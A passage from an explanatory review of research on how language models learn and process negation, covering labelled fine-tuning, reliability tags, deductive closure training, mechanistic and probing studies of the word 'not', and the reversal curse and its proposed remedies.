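| Bills are commonly part of birds | True | 83.1% | 92.7% |
| Bills are never part of birds | False | 85.1% | 94.4% |
| Bills are commonly part of human bodies | False | 78.0% | 98.1% |
| Bills are never part of human bodies | True | 2.6% | 97.2% |

Before fine-tuning, Vicuna classified almost every negated sentence as false. Afterwards, its overall accuracy was 95.7% on word pairs it had not seen in training. Two human testers agreed with only about 90% of the labels in a sample, so the model had probably learned some regularities of the dataset as well as facts about the world.

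García-Ferrero and colleagues then trained Vicuna on only one type of sentence at a time. After training on affirmative sentences, it scored 95.7% on affirmative sentences but between 5.9% and 6.8% on negated ones. After training on negated sentences, it scored about 96% on negated sentences but 4.5% on affirmative ones. Guessing would score 50%, so these low scores mean that the model gave the same answer with and without the negation.

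This is close to the two-model design, with labels added. When every training sentence is negated, a model can learn which words go with which label and ignore the negation. Vicuna had already been trained on ordinary text containing both negated and non-negated sentences, but that did not prevent the mistake.

A model trained on affirmative sentences and one form of negation can learn to handle another form, but this depends on which form it trains on. A model trained with negations such as "never" had 44.5% accuracy on phrases such as "in no context", while one trained with phrases like "in no context" scored about 95% on negated verbs.

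The dataset has 11 patterns, each based on a relation such as part-whole or antonymy. García-Ferrero and colleagues found that training on any one pattern did not carry over to all the others, and they concluded that the models relied on superficial cues. The antonym patterns make this result hard to interpret because every negated sentence in them is true. For example, "Expenditure and income are the same thing in no context" is true, and it stays true if "wood" replaces "expenditure". A model can therefore learn to answer "true" whenever it detects a negation.

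A model trained on the other patterns can learn to check whether two words are related and reverse its answer after a negation. It would then call "expenditure and income are the same thing" true, because the words are closely related. The model could make this mistake about opposites even if it handled "not" correctly.

### Tags that mark a statement as unreliable

The signal can be a string that the model doesn't already know. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, used random strings as tags, so a model could learn their meaning only from the training text. They assigned made-up aliases to famous people from a set of 4,000 and fine-tuned Pythia, a 2.8-billion-parameter autoregressive model, in two stages.

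The text for the first stage contained definitions such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "qwerty" is the tag and "xyz" the alias. It also contained questions about the aliases and their answers, for example that xyz was a queen. Definitions with one tag always matched the answers, while those with the other tag never did and might, for instance, link "abc" to Socrates when the answers described somebody who lived in the UK. Each definition and each question was a separate piece of text, so the model had to connect them through the alias.

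In the second stage, the model trained on definitions of new aliases, some with each tag, but no questions. When the researchers asked about these aliases, the model's answers matched the definitions more often when those definitions had carried the reliable tag. The second-stage text did not indicate which tag was reliable, so the difference had to come from the first stage. Krasheninnikov and colleagues, who ran the experiment with 20 random starts, describe the difference as small but significant. The difference was larger when they asked directly for the name behind an alias.

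The model made less use of the unreliable definitions when answering questions, even though it had learned to predict both kinds equally well, so poor memorisation does not explain the difference. The tags had no effect when each was right half the time. When they were right 95% of the time, the model relied more on a false definition with the tag that usually marked true ones than on a true definition with the other tag.

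The researchers could not explain why definitions with a third tag, absent from the first stage, led to better answers about names than definitions with the reliable tag. The model may mainly have learned to discount the unreliable tag, but when the researchers combined the two stages, the reliable tag did better than the third.

The researchers suggest that the tags came to mean something like "this statement is true" and "this statement is false", though they regard this as an interpretation, not an explanation. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets the result as an inference about how reliable each source is. The effect doesn't require earlier training on English, since a small model trained from scratch on a number task also showed it, though only weakly.

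In a side experiment more directly about negation, Krasheninnikov and colleagues used "is" and "is not" as the tags and skipped the first stage, so the model could rely only on its pretraining. It used the "is" statements more than the "is not" statements when asked for names, but not when asked about attributes such as the country where a person had lived. Apparently, a statement that xyz is not Cleopatra affected the model's answers about xyz's life roughly as much as a statement that xyz is Cleopatra.

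The main experiment shows that a model can learn when to rely on a statement and when to discount it, but not that the model infers the opposite of a statement it discounts.

### Training on consequences and contradictions

The methods so far need a program or a person to decide which statement is wrong. In deductive closure training, the model does this itself. Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, start from the observation that training on a statement raises its probability but not necessarily that of its consequences. Their method has four steps:

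1. Start with a statement, which can come from a trusted source or from the model.
2. Prompt the model to write statements that the first one implies and statements that contradict it.
3. Have the model estimate the probability that each is true, and choose the most probable combination of "true" and "false" that respects the implications and contradictions.
4. Fine-tune the model on the statements marked true. For fact-checking, also train it to answer "false" to those marked false.

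Suppose the model gives "Emperor Meiji was the first emperor of modern Japan" a 60% probability of being true, and "Emperor Meiji was the last Japanese emperor" 55%. If the two judgements are treated as independent, the most probable combination is that both are true, at 0.60 × 0.55 = 33%. But the statements contradict each other, so the method excludes that combination. The most probable one left is that the first is true and the second false, at 0.60 × 0.45 = 27%.

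Akyürek and colleagues tested this with the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on a collection of true and false claims. Accuracy was 71.7% with an ordinary prompt and 83.5% after training on statements the model generated itself. When the training left out the consistency check, accuracy was 77.5%.

They also used 250 pairs of similar claims of which one is true and one false, such as that the actress Zendaya grew up in the US and that she grew up in Scotland:

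| Training | Called both true | Both answers correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompt only) | 34.4% | 36.8% | 63.2% |
| Initial statements only | 20.4% | 47.6% | 72.2% |
| With contradictions | 12.0% | 47.6% | 72.0% |
| With implications and contradictions | 19.2% | 49.6% | 73.0% |

Adding contradictions made the model much less likely to accept both claims, but no more likely to get both right. The accuracy figures imply that it rejected both in about 37% of pairs, compared with 29% after training on the initial statements alone. Rejecting both is consistent, since Zendaya could have grown up in a third country, but it is still a mistake because one of the claims is true.

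Deductive closure training also helped the model infer the consequences of new facts, including some facts that the test reversed. After ordinary fine-tuning on the names of celebrities' parents, the model named the child of a given parent 2.2% of the time, compared with 48.3% after the method was used. The gains were much smaller when the test reversed descriptions of people.

These results provide little evidence about how a model first learns negation, because the method depends on the model already recognising contradictions in its prompt. They do show that fine-tuning can make some of that ability available without the prompt. If the initial statement is wrong and the model is confident of it, training will also spread the mistake to the statement's consequences, which can make the false belief more coherent.

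### Labels and corrections in ordinary text

Ordinary text can mark a statement as false by correcting it. An article might say, "Sydney is not the capital of Australia. The capital is Canberra." To predict "Canberra", a model has to lower the probability of "Sydney", much as in unlikelihood training, but the text also supplies the right answer. García-Ferrero and colleagues argue, however, that predicting text provides little signal about negation, because a word like "not" seldom helps to predict the other words in a sentence. If they are right, labels supply a signal that text mostly lacks.

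The continuation task blurs the distinction further, because a program created its labels automatically from Wikipedia. Even with strict rules about which sentences to use, the researchers found about 3.2 million negated sentences that follow another sentence. A model that predicts the next token in the same articles also has to choose between "It displayed" and "It didn't display". The continuation task puts more emphasis on this choice, because every example depends on the negation, while in ordinary training it affects one prediction among many. *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* cites an estimate that about a quarter of English sentences contain a negation, so passages in which "not" changes what comes next may be scarcer than the word itself.

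The experiment with reliability tags is better evidence that text alone can provide the signal. Pythia was trained only to predict tokens, and it learned to discount one kind of definition because other text contradicted it. But the conditions were unusually favourable. About a thousand definitions carried each tag, and the tag always came directly before the statement. Corrections in ordinary text vary in wording, and many appear in a different document from the mistake.

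## How trained models process the word "not"

The training methods above raise scores on negated questions, but the scores don't show why a model gives a wrong answer. The model may have ignored "not", or it may have processed the word correctly and then lost its effect before answering. In 2026, two groups of researchers examined the internal workings of trained models to find out which happens.

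### Repeating the original answer

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, built 105,048 pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?". One question in each pair is negated with "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". The questions come from six existing collections and cover facts, reasoning and pictures.

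Researchers asked eight models each ordinary question and its negated version separately, and kept the pairs in which the model got the ordinary question right. They then measured how often the model gave the same answer to the negated question. When the answer changed, they checked whether the new one was still the right kind of thing. For example, "carrot" would fail if the question called for a city.

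| Model | Repeated the original answer | Changed answers of the right kind |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.1% | 87.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.9% | 94.3% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 54.0% | 93.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 52.6% | 96.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.0% | 95.5% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.1% | 96.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.7% | 95.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.4% | 97.8% |

The open models repeated an answer more often when they were more confident in it. Models also favoured certain answers to negated questions of a given type, and they usually repeated the original answer more often when it was one of those.

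Some of these repetitions may be reasonable guesses about what the questioner meant. People rarely ask what is not the capital of Spain, so a chat model may treat "not" as a typing mistake. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna check the questions, but told it not to reject any for being unusual. This explanation would also account for the link with confidence, since a model that is more confident in "Madrid" has more reason to treat "not" as a mistake. People are unlikely to type "by no means" by accident, so comparing the four negations would help to test the explanation.

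### Weakening "Madrid"

The models in these studies compute a list of numbers for each token and update it layer by layer. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, while neurons work on one token at a time. The model predicts the next token from the numbers at the last position. Researchers use activation patching to find out which parts matter. They run the model on both versions of a question and replace one part's output in one run with its output from the other. If the answer shifts towards the other version's answer, that part contributes to the difference.

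Yoon and colleagues did most of this work on Gemma 3 12B, using questions where it had successfully changed its answer. The effect of "not" mainly reached words such as "the capital of" in layers 8 to 11 and the last position in layers 22 to 25, with very little going straight from "not" to the last position. By then, "not" changed the numbers at the last position in much the same way across questions. Subtracting the average change brought back the original answer in 41.8% of cases, compared with 4.6% without it. The same subtraction at layer 24 had a much smaller effect in Qwen3.5 9B and almost none in Llama 3.1 8B, although the effect in Llama was larger at an earlier layer.

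Three things then happen in the later layers:

- Some heads pay less attention to "Spain" and so give less support to "Madrid". In one head, attention to such words fell from 36.3% to 8.6%.
- Other heads pay more attention to "the capital of", which supports cities in general.
- Some neurons favour a particular city, such as Paris.

When the researchers restored five attention heads and 256 neurons to their values from the ordinary question, the model returned to its original answer 56.3% of the time. Restoring random heads and neurons had little effect on the model's preference.

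Yoon and colleagues contrast Gemma's processing of "not" with psychological accounts in which people first represent the original meaning and then use it to decide what to exclude. When asked "What is not the capital of Spain?", Gemma instead retrieves "Madrid" less strongly and shifts towards a default answer. If that default is "Paris", it correctly answers the Spain question. But for "What is not the capital of France?", the shift towards "Paris" counteracts the suppression of "Paris" as the capital.

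The evidence that the neurons promote an alternative answer is mixed. Doubling the changes in the 256 neurons made the original answer much less likely, but it also made the alternative slightly less likely, so most of the effect came from suppressing the original answer.

Suppression also occurred when the model failed, but it was weaker. The same head's attention to words like "Spain" fell only from 38.1% to 17.2%. Strengthening the changes in the selected heads and neurons fixed some failures, but the model still repeated its answer in 57.6% of them. The researchers found no sign in any of four models that the selected heads supported the original answer more in the questions that failed. Weak suppression therefore explains some of the failures, but it is unclear why confident answers are harder to change.

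### Training for a stronger correction

Yoon and colleagues used this diagnosis to design a training objective, Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT). It trains the model to exaggerate the change that "not" already makes to its scores for the next word.

Suppose "Madrid" scores 10 on the ordinary question and "Paris", the runner-up, scores 6. Adding "not" changes the scores to 9 and 7, so the model still answers "Madrid". ALiT multiplies these changes until another word leads "Madrid" by 4, the original gap. Here the multiplier is also 4, which gives "Madrid" 6 and "Paris" 10, and these scores become the training target. A more confident original answer has a larger gap and so needs a larger correction. A second penalty keeps the model's answers to ordinary questions from changing.

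They trained Gemma 3 12B on one collection of factual questions and compared ALiT with three other methods. These are the results on the other five collections:

| Training | Changed the answer | Changed answers of the right kind | Variety of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 96.6% | 80.1% |
| ALiT | 85.0% | 97.6% | 76.3% |
| Penalty on the original answer (unlikelihood) | 89.4% | 57.7% | 84.5% |
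| Fine-tuning on an alternative answer | 86.5% | 99.1% | 39.1% |
| Preferring an alternative to the original (DPO) | 99.2% | 52.6% | 83.7% |

Variety is the share of answers that differ from the most common answer of their type. The unlikelihood penalty and DPO changed more answers than ALiT did, but often to answers of the wrong type. Fine-tuning on alternatives made the model repeat a few answers. ALiT avoided both problems, and the model's average score on four general tests fell only from 78.0% to 77.7%.

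After ALiT, the model still changed original answers less often when they matched its favourite (40.2%) than when they did not (67.1%). Both figures are below the overall rate of 85.0%, so the paper must have averaged them differently, but it doesn't explain how.

### Late attention that overrides "not"

In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied six models of about 7 billion parameters each, all base models, which have not been trained as assistants. They used 648 negated prompts, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", and paired each with a version that had "indeed" in place of "not". They then compared the model's scores for two answers, such as "dog" and "frog". The models preferred the right answer in 92% to 97% of cases with "indeed", but in only 45% to 58% with "not".

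Yet in at least 95% of pairs, "not" moved the scores in the right direction, making "dog" more likely relative to "frog" than "indeed" did. A model might favour "frog" by 100 to 1 with "indeed" and by 2 to 1 with "not", which is still wrong but shows a response to the negation. This is a weak test, since a drop to 90 to 1 would also count.

The stronger evidence comes from restricting attention in the later layers. From a chosen layer onwards, the researchers let the last position attend only to itself and to a start marker that carries no meaning. Accuracy on negated prompts rose from 50.5% to 67.8% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 45.2% to 65.9% in Mistral 7B. The other four models gained between 8 and 16 points.

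The weights stayed the same, so the models must already have had information that favoured the right answer. Attention in later layers overrode this information by promoting words associated with "amphibian", whether or not the prompt negated it. The gains are slightly overstated because Zhou and colleagues chose the best layer for each model using the same prompts they used to measure the gains. Even with the best layer, the models still got about a third of the negated prompts wrong.

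They also tested versions of OLMo 2 saved during pretraining. Accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply early on, then rose and levelled off. This suggests the model learned the association before it learned to limit it, so a negation test on a briefly trained model could give a misleadingly poor result.

### Suppression or construction

A model could complete "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" in two ways. It could activate animals in general and then lower the scores of amphibians, which Zhou and colleagues call suppression. Or it could form a representation of "not an amphibian" that itself raises the scores of mammals, which they call construction.

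Zhou and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B construct a representation of the negated phrase and also suppress the original concept. In Llama, information about "not" reaches the negated word by about layer 4, and attention around layer 14 carries the result to the last position. They translated the output of the middle layers into the words it makes more or less likely. For "not gas" it promoted "solid", and for "not located near the ocean" it promoted "inland". According to labels from another language model, promoted words were related to the negated phrase in over 80% of examples, and suppressed words were related to the original concept in over 30%. They conclude that construction contributes more than suppression.

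The two percentages may exaggerate the difference. The language model could check ten promoted words in each of several layers, and one match was enough. Suppressed words may also be harder to recognise, since a model can lower the score of "frog" without making it one of the ten lowest-scoring words.

The antonym learner in the village would also go from "not gas" to "solid", so this kind of construction is weak evidence that the model has a general concept of negation.

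Yoon and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues agree on several points. In both accounts, "not" first affects nearby words and then reaches the last position through the middle layers. Both find suppression of the original answer alongside promotion of alternatives, and both find that this machinery is active in models that answer wrongly. They differ on these points:

| | Yoon and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
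|---|---|---|
| What the model promotes | A usual favourite of the right type | Concepts that fit the negated phrase |
| Role of suppression | Central | Smaller than that of construction |
| Why the answer is wrong | The correction is too weak or favours the original answer | Later attention overrides a correct result |

The two studies may disagree largely because they used different questions. "Not an amphibian" picks out a group with familiar members, such as mammals, so a model has something to construct. "Not the capital of Spain" excludes only one city, so a model's default choice among the rest is as good as any other. Yoon and colleagues also traced chat models, whereas Zhou and colleagues used base models. Running both sets of questions on the same model would show whether it uses different methods for different questions.

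The explanations of failure may also overlap, because the heads that carry support from "Spain" to "Madrid" in Gemma could be the same kind that promote "frog" in Llama. But removing the support carried by five such heads fixed only about 5% of Gemma's repeated answers, so this is unproven.

### Probes for truth

Another way to look inside a model is to train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal numbers. Researchers run the model on statements labelled true or false and record these numbers at the end of each statement. They then look for weights that make the weighted sum of the numbers high for true statements and low for false ones. The weights define a direction in the space of internal numbers, often called a truth direction.

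Negated statements are essential for testing such a probe, because truth and association coincide in affirmative ones:

| Statement | True? | Do the city and country go together? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Japan | No | No |
| Paris is not in France | No | Yes |
| Paris is not in Japan | Yes | No |

A probe trained only on affirmative statements may have learned only association, in which case it will get every negated statement wrong. Training only on negated statements doesn't help, because the probe can learn the reverse of the association.

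Success on all four kinds is much better evidence. Suppose the model represented association and negation only as two separate numbers. Let a be 1 if the city and country go together and −1 if not, and let n be 1 if the sentence contains "not" and −1 if it doesn't. The probe's score is then

score = u × a + v × n + c

where u, v and c are fixed. For the two true statements, a and n have opposite signs, so u and v cancel and their scores add up to 2c. The scores of the two false statements also add up to 2c. The probe therefore can't score both true statements above both false ones. If it does so for cities it wasn't trained on, the model must already have combined the negation with the fact.

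Marks and Tegmark (2023) found in *The Geometry of Truth* that probes worked better on new kinds of statement when they were trained on statements together with their opposites. Including sentences with "not" helped with other negated sentences. Probes can also fail on opposites that don't contain "not". *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), which compares published probes with classifiers that see only a statement's wording, reports that a probe trained on "larger than" and tested on "smaller than" scored 0.07 in a model with 13 billion parameters, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, and 0.55 in one with 70 billion.

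Bürger and colleagues (2024) proposed that a model has one direction that separates true from false in every statement, and another that does so for affirmative statements but reverses for negated ones. The reversing direction matches the association column in the table. A probe trained on affirmative statements can pick up a mixture of the two directions. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) summarises and tests this explanation.

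Bürger and colleagues looked at a single layer, so Poulis and colleagues repeated the analysis across the layers of Llama 3.1 8B. Probes trained on affirmative statements classified such statements almost perfectly from layer 4, but between layers 4 and 10 they ranked almost all false negated statements above true ones. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both affirmative and negated statements. The reversing direction accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation at layer 7, compared with 10% for the general direction. The two directions were equal at layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied, and the general direction dominated in later layers. The model therefore seems to represent association first and combine it with "not" afterwards.

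Whether a probe carries over to negation may also depend on the model. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested this on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and Poulis and colleagues report that it found strong generalisation across simple logical changes to statements. Even a good probe responds to more than truth. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) found that preceding sentences often changed a probe's output even when they shouldn't have affected whether the statement was true.

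### When probes and answers disagree

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared probes with the models' own answers on negated statements about cities. He tested six base models and the assistants made from them by further training, called post-training. The scores below measure how well each separates true statements from false ones. A score of zero is equivalent to guessing, 4.54 is perfect, and a negative score means ranking false statements above true ones.

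| Model | Probe, base model | Answers, base model | Answers, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |

Laubrock concludes that the base models represented whether negated statements were true, that several failed to use this information in their answers, and that post-training fixed this failure. The Gemma base models rarely gave either of the requested answers, so their scores are less reliable.

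The perfect probe scores are weaker evidence than they look, because Laubrock seems to have trained these probes on negated statements alone, so they could have succeeded by reversing the association. When he applied a probe trained on affirmative statements to the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, it got the negated statements the wrong way round, as an association probe would. After fine-tuning, it got them the right way round. These base models may therefore not have combined "not" with the fact, or may have done so in a form that this probe did not detect.

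In both models, copying the fine-tuned model's activity after the statement into the base model corrected the answers. This patching result is inconclusive because the copied activity already contained the fine-tuned model's processing of the statement. In OLMo 2, fine-tuning had also changed how the model represented the statement itself.

Zhou and colleagues improved the answers by removing late attention, without any further training. This is better evidence that a model can process "not" correctly and still answer wrongly than Kassner and Schütze's result. Their BERT got a perfect score after labelled fine-tuning, but fine-tuning changes the weights, so the score can't show whether the model had already learned something about "not". A model trained on statements and their negations might also have learned something about "not" and still fail to complete "Ada is not [blank]".

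A probe doesn't change the model's weights. Researchers could train one on true and false sentences, both affirmative and negated, about some of the subjects and test it on the others. They should also probe an untrained copy of the network to check how much of the result comes from the probe's training. If the probe succeeds only on the trained model, they could change the model's activity along the probe's direction and see whether its completions change. If the completions stay the same, the model may contain the information without using it.

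## Facts learned in one direction only

A trained model can represent whether a statement is true and still answer questions about it wrongly. It can also store a fact in a form that works in only one direction. For example, a model trained on text saying that Daphne Barrington directed a certain film may name the film when asked about her, yet be unable to say who directed it. Researchers call this the reversal curse. It affects tests of negation because a model has to recall some consequences of a statement in the opposite order to the statement itself, and it can miss these without misunderstanding "not".

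### When a fact can be reversed

The usual summary of the reversal curse is that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". This inference is valid when A and B refer to the same individual. If Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space, then the first woman in space was Valentina Tereshkova. But most sentences of the form "A is B" can't be reversed. For example, "a robin is a bird" does not imply that a bird is a robin.

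Reversal is also valid for relations with a known inverse. "Ann is Ben's parent" implies "Ben is Ann's child". Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) state more generally in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* that a model trained on "A R B" should be able to answer questions about "B R⁻¹ A", where R⁻¹ is the inverse of the relation R. Swapping A and B without inverting the relation may produce a false sentence. A model that swapped them this way for every relation would avoid the reversal curse but make other mistakes, as BERT did when it treated random relations as symmetric.

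The inverse may also carry less information. "Who is Ben's mother?" has one right answer, but "Who is Ann's child?" may have several.

### Invented people and real celebrities

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, tested this by fine-tuning GPT-3 on facts about people who do not exist. GPT-4 generated the names and descriptions, and the researchers paired them at random and divided the pairs into three groups of 30:

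- In one group, the name always comes first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'".
- In another, the description comes first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne".
- In the last, each fact appears in both orders, in separate documents, so that the model has examples of facts that can be reversed.

Each fact appeared in 30 different wordings per order, which made 3,600 short documents in all. The researchers then asked about the people in the first two groups, using wordings that were not in the training text. These are the results for the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters:

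| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% is partly due to the scoring, which required an exact match. A long description is harder to match exactly than a name.

A model might have learned something about the reversed fact and still not give the right name. To test this, Berglund and colleagues compared the probabilities the model assigned to the right name and to another name chosen at random from the training text. They found no significant difference in any of 12 runs, three for each of four sizes of GPT-3. The right name was slightly less probable on average in 11 of the runs, but the runs are not independent evidence because they all used the same 30 facts.

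More data also did not help. After training on 40,000 documents, the smallest model answered 99.9% of the questions correctly when the description came first in both training and test, and none when the order was reversed. The third group of facts did not help either, although a learner could have inferred from it that these sentences are true in either order.

The same thing happened with instructions. The researchers trained Llama 1 models with 7 to 30 billion parameters on instructions that each linked a question to an answer. Some models were trained on instructions with the question first ("Answer this question with 'Charlotte's Web'") and others on instructions with the answer first ("Answer with 'Charlotte's Web' when you see this question"). When later asked the questions, the question-first models answered correctly more than 80% of the time, compared with less than 7% for the answer-first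 models.

To look for the curse in real facts, Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It answered 79% of the questions correctly, which gave them 1,573 parent-child pairs. They then asked it to name a child of each parent. GPT-4 could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but not Tom Cruise as her son. It answered only 33% of the reversed questions correctly, even with ten attempts at each. They reversed only the facts GPT-4 had got right, so it is fairer to compare the 33% with 100% than with 79%.

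This experiment is weaker evidence about the cause, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what text GPT-4 was trained on. People write about Tom Cruise far more often than about his mother, so the training text probably contains few sentences that start with her. GPT-4's later training may also have taught it to avoid revealing information about private individuals. The Llama 1 base models had no such training, but they were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

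Two other groups independently found the same asymmetry. Berglund and colleagues report that Allen-Zhu and Li found that models trained from scratch failed completely to reverse facts, so the curse isn't limited to fine-tuning. Grosse and colleagues estimated how much individual training examples influenced the outputs of pretrained models with up to 52 billion parameters. Examples that gave the two parts of a fact in the same order as the question had far more influence than examples that gave them in reverse.

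People also find some things, such as the alphabet, harder to recall backwards. But someone who has learned who directed a film can usually do better than guessing when asked which film that person directed.

### Facts in the prompt

The reversal curse, in which models fail to reverse statements they were trained on, largely disappears when the statement is in the prompt. For each statement, Berglund and colleagues gave GPT-3 models three worked examples, then the statement in one order, and asked for it in the other. All the models answered every question correctly except the smallest, which missed about 3% in one direction.

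In the 2025 comparison of fine-tuning and prompting described earlier, Lampinen and colleagues found a similar but less extreme gap for syllogisms. Writing out its reasoning will not necessarily help a model, because the model must recall a fact before it can reverse it. A model asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is could answer if it first wrote "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer", but nothing in the question would prompt it to write about Tom Cruise.

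Multiple-choice questions fall between these two cases, because the prompt contains the possible answers but not the fact. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned six chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on the first two groups of invented people, then asked the models questions with and without four answer options. The ranges below cover all six models. Scores without options measure how many words of the right answer the model produced. Guessing among the four options gives 25%.

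| Order in training | Question | Without options | With four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | What is this person known for? | 91.5–97.4% | 65.3–74.7% |
| Name, then description | Who fits this description? | 0.3–3.9% | 64.8–78.3% |
| Description, then name | What is this person known for? | 4.9–11.1% | 24.2–28.2% |
| Description, then name | Who fits this description? | 84.6–94.2% | 22.3–31.4% |

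On questions without answer options, the models showed the usual reversal curse. On multiple-choice questions, their success depended on how the training text had phrased the fact. They could choose the right description for a name and the right name for a description if the person's name had come first in the training text. The same models could do neither if the description had come first, even though they could usually supply the right name without options.

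To find out why, Lin and colleagues asked some of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing an answer. The models began this fact with a person's name 70.5% to 100% of the time, whether or not the training text had put the name first. For example, Llama 2 13B was trained on the fact that Uriah Hawthorne composed "Abyssal Melodies". When asked to pick the composer from four names, it wrote that Xavier Pendleton had composed the piece, and chose him.

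Lin and colleagues conclude that models understand that the name and the description refer to the same person, and have trouble only with recalling the fact backwards. A simpler explanation also fits their results. If the training text put the name first, a model can go from each of the four names to a description and choose the name whose description matches, using only the direction in which it learned the fact. The researchers reject the idea that the models only learned which names and descriptions occur together, since that would have worked equally well for either order. But a one-way link from name to description would produce the pattern they found.

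Multiple-choice tests of negation could go wrong in the same way. A model may choose "short" for Ada because it can check each option against what it remembers about her, or it may fail because the options lead it to start from the wrong word.

### Why the return route is missing

Training an autoregressive model on "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" adjusts its weights to make the title more likely after the name. The model does not have to predict the name from the title, because the name comes first. Berglund and colleagues suggest that the update changes the model's representation of Daphne Barrington to include something about the film, while its representation of the film stays much as it was. The update depends only on the prediction the model is making at the time, even though it would make sense to update both representations.

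The laws of probability don't require a model to connect a sentence with its reversal either. The two are different strings, so a model can give one a high probability and the other a low one without contradiction, and nothing in training compares them.

This can be proved for very simple models. Jeon and colleagues consider a one-layer autoregressive model that trains on the two-word text "A B", with all the relevant weights starting at zero. As training continues, the probability of B after A approaches 1, but the probability of A after B stays at exactly one divided by the number of words in the vocabulary, which is 0.002% for a vocabulary of 50,000 words. Jeon and colleagues adapted this result from a 2024 theorem by Zhu and colleagues about slightly longer sequences.

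A real model would do better than this in one respect, because it would answer a question about somebody's wife with a name. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* that even giving a model the connection between the two relations is not enough for it to infer the reversed facts. They train a one-layer model on facts such as "Alice's husband is Bob" and represent "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband", which in effect builds in the fact that the two relations are inverses. After training on the forward facts alone, the model gives Alice exactly the same score as any other wife when it is asked who Bob's wife is.

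An example with one couple illustrates roughly what happens. Each row below shows how much a name in the question adds to the score of each of the two possible answers.

| Name in the question | Score for "Alice" | Score for "Bob" |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0 | 1 |
| Bob | 0 | 0 |

The forward fact requires only one high score, where "Alice" leads to "Bob". In this kind of model, training tends towards the matrix of scores that gets the training questions right with the smallest nuclear norm, a measure of size that is low when a matrix's rows are multiples of one another. No training question has Bob's name in it, so his row stays at zero. With more couples, Bob's row would contain a zero for every wife, so Alice would score no higher than the others.

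The proof assumes that the model's attention always gives equal weight to the name and the relation. Ma and colleagues also trained such a model on ten couples, and its learned weights matched the prediction. Neither theorem covers a model with many layers, but both are consistent with the zero scores that much larger models get in practice.

### Ways of adding a return route

Ma and colleagues propose a remedy that follows from the same picture. They add sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob" to the training data, and call them an identity bridge. These sentences contain no information about who is married to whom, but they require high scores in two more places:

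| Name in the question | Score for "Alice" | Score for "Bob" |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 1 |
| Bob | x | 1 |

If the other three scores are fixed at 1 and x is between 0 and 1, the nuclear norm is

√(4 + (1 − x)²)

The size of the matrix is 2.24 when x is 0 and falls to its minimum of 2 when x is 1. The smallest matrix therefore includes a link from Bob back to Alice that no training sentence stated. The word "wife" or "husband" in the question then determines which of the two names the model gives. In the full proof, training fixes the margins instead of the scores, and the theorem is that the right answer scores higher than every other answer.

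In a real language model, the plain version of the bridge failed. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters on 100 invented couples, and it never learned to name the wives. About 60% of the time, it said that the wife of Bob was Bob. A reworded version did better. It consisted of these questions and answers, with the first repeated six times:

- The name of Alice's husband is? Bob.
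- The wife of Alice's husband is? Alice.
- The name of Bob is? Bob.

After this training, the model answered "The wife of Bob is?" correctly about half the time. None of the training sentences goes from Bob to Alice, but the answer follows from replacing "Alice's husband" with "Bob" in the second sentence. The model may have learned that whatever shares the name "Bob" also shares the wife. This resembles how Huang and colleagues' models inferred a person's language from their home city. Accuracy depended on the length of the names, falling from nearly 100% when single numbers stood in for names to only 10% when each name was three tokens long.

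A more direct remedy is to train the model on backward text. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) used each training passage twice, once normally and once with its words in reverse order. In the reversed passage, the film's title comes before the director's name, so the model must predict the name from the title. The researchers compare reversed text to a second language, which means that what the model learns from it must carry over to ordinary English.

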